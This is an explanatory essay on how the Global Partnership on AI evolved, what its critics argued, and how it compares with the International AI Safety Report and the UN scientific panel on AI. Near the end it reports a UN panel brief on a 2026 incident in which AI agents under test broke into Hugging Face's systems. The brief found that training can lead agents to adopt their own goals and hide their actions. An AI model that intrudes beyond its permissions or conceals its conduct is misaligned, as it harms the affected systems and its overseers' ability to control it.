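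Since the merger, a Plenary of all member governments, deciding by consensus, now has to approve any output that carries the GPAI name. Outputs can include policy analysis, guidance documents and frameworks, so GPAI has also moved away from the 2022 rule that kept it out of high-level policy. For a typical report, the OECD secretariat drafts an outline with the experts, and the Plenary comments on it. The secretariat then writes the full text in consultation with the experts, and the Plenary approves it.

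GPAI thereby gained a text that governments endorse, like the IPCC's, which its earlier rules had not provided for. But in the merged GPAI, OECD staff write the text, and the 2024 plan has no separate round of outside review like the IPCC's.

Experts and centres can still run their own projects, but GPAI's budget does not fund them. They must give governments three weeks to comment before publishing, and must use a related but visibly different brand. The applied projects that were GPAI's main work in 2020 can therefore continue outside its official programme, although the Plenary can also adopt them.

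GPAI now has 46 member countries plus the European Union, and more than 500 experts, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. The Plenary meets twice a year, and a smaller Steering Group prepares its decisions. Ministers meet separately as the Council. Singapore and South Korea co-chaired its most recent meeting, in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. In their summary (GPAI, 2026), the co-chairs described GPAI's core mission as "championing" human-centric, safe and trustworthy AI that promotes growth and well-being.

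## Was the idea of a scientific authority lost?

GPAI's critics agree that something went wrong between the proposal and the partnership, but disagree about what GPAI should have been. Some wanted its experts to be free from interference, while others wanted them to be able to shape policy. The critics said less about the role the IPCC comparison suggests, which is to regularly review what researchers know about AI.

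### What the critics wanted

In August 2019, the month of the Biarritz summit, the *Nature* editorial *International AI ethics panel must be independent* called for the new group to be supported and protected from undue influence. It described the group as a committee to advise on the ethics of AI, which is a different job from reviewing research. The editorial appeared before GPAI existed, so it is evidence of an early worry about undue influence, but not that the worry came true. GPAI's 2022 rules met about half of the editorial's demand, since governments could stop a project from starting but could not rewrite its conclusions.

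Andrew Wyckoff thinks, in his Brookings commentary, that GPAI's most basic problem was that people understood its mission differently. France had told the 2019 G7 summit that the new body would propose guidelines for developing AI. Experts therefore joined expecting to recommend policies and take part in international policymaking, but governments wanted only practical tools from them. Wyckoff writes that this frustrated the experts and led to "a dearth of useful outputs", which made GPAI less visible.

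Wyckoff was not a neutral observer, because the merger he welcomes strengthened his former employer, the OECD. He ran its science, technology and innovation directorate for more than a decade, until July 2023, according to the OECD's profile, *Andrew Wyckoff*. He also oversaw the development of a working party on AI there, according to Brookings' profile, *Andrew Wyckoff*. This does not make his account of the misunderstanding wrong, and he was well placed to see it. But his low opinion of GPAI's output is also part of the argument for the merger, and he does not support that opinion by going through GPAI's projects. At least one of them, the review of recommender systems, seems to have been useful.

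Backovsky and Bryson are harsher, describing GPAI as "continuously stifled by national interference", with an unclear purpose and a limited mandate. At the Tokyo meeting in 2022, they write, government members spent an inordinate amount of time trying and failing to persuade one member to admit another democracy. They contrast GPAI with the UN, Chatham House and some technology companies, which in their experience bring in experts briefly to answer questions the organisation already has, then take responsibility for the result and often write it up themselves.

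Bryson was one of the experts GPAI frustrated, so the article is a better guide to how the work felt than to why governments acted as they did. It does show how many ideas of GPAI's purpose were in circulation:

- Experts at first heard that they should produce AI tools and other public goods attractive enough to draw more countries towards the liberal democracies. This language faded as Singapore took a leading role.
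- Lynne Parker, the American official who had objected to the plan in January 2020, told Politico after the launch that GPAI should be "a good counter to China".
- Some experts believed that the real aim was to make governments competent enough to negotiate with technology companies.

None of these required a review of the research. Wyckoff writes that Canada and France wanted the experts' meeting to "emulate an IPCC for AI", but if so, they did not give it the rules to do that.

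Backovsky and Bryson also wanted something other than an IPCC. Their model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and has a political role. They think the United States was wrong to resist this combination in GPAI. They regret the loss of a body that could help govern AI, and a purely scientific panel would not have satisfied them.

### Does the climate model fit AI?

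Backovsky and Bryson also give a reason to doubt that an IPCC for AI was ever a good idea. They write that the sponsors presented AI to governments as a natural object, like the climate, that needed a new science. Some of their informants said that G7 governments soon felt misled. AI is a technology, and what it does depends on who builds it and under what rules. For example, a finding about how far recommender systems push people towards harmful content may stop being true when a platform changes its algorithm or a government changes the law.

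This is a real difficulty, but the IPCC faces a version of it. Future warming depends on what governments do about emissions, so scientists estimate the warming under different emissions paths. An AI panel could make its findings conditional in the same way. It would have to revise them more often, because the IPCC's cycle of six or seven years would be much too slow.

Someone who accepts Backovsky and Bryson's argument against the climate model should be more critical of GPAI's design. If the effects of AI depend on the rules around it, experts on AI need to study those rules, and by their account GPAI's steering committee had ruled that out.

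### The OECD and American membership

Parker's complaint about duplicating the OECD's work on AI policy is a better argument for GPAI's defenders, because it was a sensible reason to give GPAI different work.

But the division of labour did not hold. Wyckoff credits the OECD with "practical building blocks": a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems, a way of tracking AI incidents and a planned toolkit for problems such as bias in training data. These are close to what governments had wanted from GPAI. His list does not include a regular assessment of the research. The OECD's role is therefore a good reason to keep GPAI out of policy advice, but not to leave out scientific assessment.

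The other argument for GPAI's design is that it brought in the United States. Backovsky and Bryson write that the United States and India were the founding members the others most wanted and worked hardest to get. A panel without the United States would have lacked the government with the most direct authority over many of the leading AI companies. The United States accounts for about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

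How far this justifies the design depends on what the Americans would have refused. In 2020 Kratsios publicly objected to a body that set standards or made policy. A review of published research does neither, so Canada and France might have kept an assessment role and still won American support. There is no record that they offered this.

Some of the loss may also be imaginary, because the 2018 mandate never set up a scientific assessment. This counts against the claim that the later changes destroyed an IPCC for AI, but it does not justify GPAI's design. Canada and France can instead be criticised for advertising a scientific authority that they did not write into their plans.

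### Two later bodies

Calls for such an authority continued after the name changed. In October 2019, *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence* urged Switzerland to support a scientific UN panel to assess the rise of AI (Kohler, Oberholzer and Zahn, 2019). Governments have since set up two bodies to do this kind of work.

The countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in Britain, in November 2023 asked for a series of reports on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), brings together the evidence on what these systems can do, the risks they pose and how to make them safer. More than 100 experts contributed, and the chair is Yoshua Bengio, who earlier co-chaired GPAI's Responsible AI working group. The team also publishes updates between editions, such as *International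 AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), on technical safeguards and risk management.

The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate from the Philippines. Its members published a preliminary report in July 2026 for the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva for all 193 member states (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

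| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Synthesise evidence on general-purpose AI: capabilities, risks and safety | Synthesise research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, excluding military uses |
| Experts | More than 100, led by a chair | 40, serving three-year terms |
| Role of governments | Nominate an advisory panel, alongside the UN, the OECD and the EU | Appoint the members, through the General Assembly |
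| Control of the text | The experts have full discretion | The members have full discretion |
| Government approval | Not required | Not required |
| Support staff | UK AI Security Institute | UN digital technology office, with other UN bodies |
| Output | Full reports, with updates between them | Annual reports and shorter briefs |
| Latest | Full report, February 2026 | Preliminary report, July 2026; second brief, November 2026 |

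Neither body has adopted the IPCC's line-by-line approval. In this respect both are closer to GPAI, whose experts also controlled their own conclusions and published them with a disclaimer. The UN panel's report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the UN or of any government.

So the lack of government approval cannot explain why GPAI did not produce an authoritative assessment. The clearer difference is that governments told both later bodies to review the evidence on AI as a whole, while GPAI's experts proposed separate projects. The level of agreement also differs. The UN panel's report represents a "broad consensus" of its 40 members, none of whom has to endorse every point, whereas three project leads could approve a GPAI report.

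The UN panel's members also say where the evidence is insufficient. They could not yet conclude with confidence whether AI's productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for whole economies, or how AI will affect jobs. Though disappointing, this answer can help a government plan its labour policy.

Their first brief, in September 2026, was about an incident that summer in which AI agents (systems that act on their own to reach a goal) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. It distinguished what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. The second brief was about how countries can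 benefit from AI. Its main finding, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), was that they can use or adapt existing systems instead of building the most advanced models themselves. The second brief is closer than the first to the 2018 mandate's concern with adoption.

In the preliminary report, the panel lists GPAI among several venues for discussing AI and calls each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It also misnames GPAI as "the OECD–general purpose AI partnership". This may only be an editing mistake, since GPAI is also a common abbreviation for general-purpose AI, but it fits Wyckoff's complaint about GPAI's low visibility.

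### How independent are they?

Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the panel's administration. The Global North, he writes, "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Yet in GPAI, which was founded mostly by wealthy countries, governments had kept a veto over every project.

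The panel had this freedom but lacked rules. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution and left the panel to work out its own procedures. In the IPCC, governments decide the procedures together. Oweke thinks the panel needs rigorous methods for choosing evidence and reviewing drafts if scientists are to trust it. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, Britain similarly asked them to publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreement.

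The UN panel's members wrote their first report within about three months of their first meeting, before they had consulted widely with outside experts. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, found no explanation in the report of how the panel settles disagreements or chooses its priorities. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their donations, and it had not published its members' financial interests. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues also criticise the panel for relying on evidence from AI developers even though the panel itself warns that developers assess their own products.

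They say that none of this proves anyone has captured the panel. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it, so the criticism comes from a supporter of the idea. They asked whether governments filter the panel's output, and the UN stated in September that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The questions about money and members' interests are harder to dismiss.

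The Safety Report has a different weakness, its dependence on one country. The British government commissioned it and houses its secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The experts control the content, which limits Britain's influence, but the series might not survive if Britain lost interest.

### The American position since 2025

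Kratsios, who had announced American support for GPAI in 2020, had returned to government by September 2025 as director of the White House science office. In a UN debate that month, he said the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to put AI under "centralized control" or govern it worldwide, according to Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* (2025). CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* reports that he also dismissed existential risk from AI as an "ideological fixation".

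The United States opposed the UN panel even though the panel has no power to control anyone and its reports may not prescribe policy. In February 2026 it forced a vote on the panel's 40 members and called the panel "a significant overreach", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. The American government also declined to back the 2026 Safety Report, although it had backed the previous one. It has not ruled out all cooperation, and in June a State Department official saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

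These events weaken the argument that an AI panel needed the United States. Both bodies published reports without its support, and two of the UN panel's members are American scientists. But publishing is easier than getting a hostile government to use the findings, and it is too early to know how much influence either body will have.

They also make it less certain that Canada and France could have had both American membership and a scientific assessment in 2020, since barring the UN panel from prescribing policy did not win American support in 2026. The comparison is imperfect because GPAI was a group of friendly countries that Kratsios could present as a check on China, while the UN panel has two Chinese members.

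### Would the IPAI have done better?

Governments would probably not have asked for two new scientific assessments if they had thought GPAI was already providing one. A shortage of willing scientists was not the problem, since Bengio worked for GPAI before leading the Safety Report.

Demand for an assessment probably grew with the technology, so governments had not necessarily felt the gap since 2020. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release, by early 2023, and a minister who had been content with applied projects in 2020 might then have wanted an assessment as well.

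The claim that the IPAI would have filled the gap is even harder to defend. The Safety Report concentrates on what AI systems can do and what could go wrong, and the 2018 mandate listed neither among its possible topics. Canada and France had not given their experts control over the text either. Their 2019 draft would have required governments to advance the panel's conclusions, so governments would have had good reason to want a say in the wording. The IPAI could have ended up producing cautious reports that every member could accept.

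A panel that started work in 2019 would have had more time, though. It could have made its mistakes over methods, funding and conflicts of interest while few people were watching, and corrected them before ChatGPT appeared. The UN panel had to publish its first findings while it was still working out how to operate.
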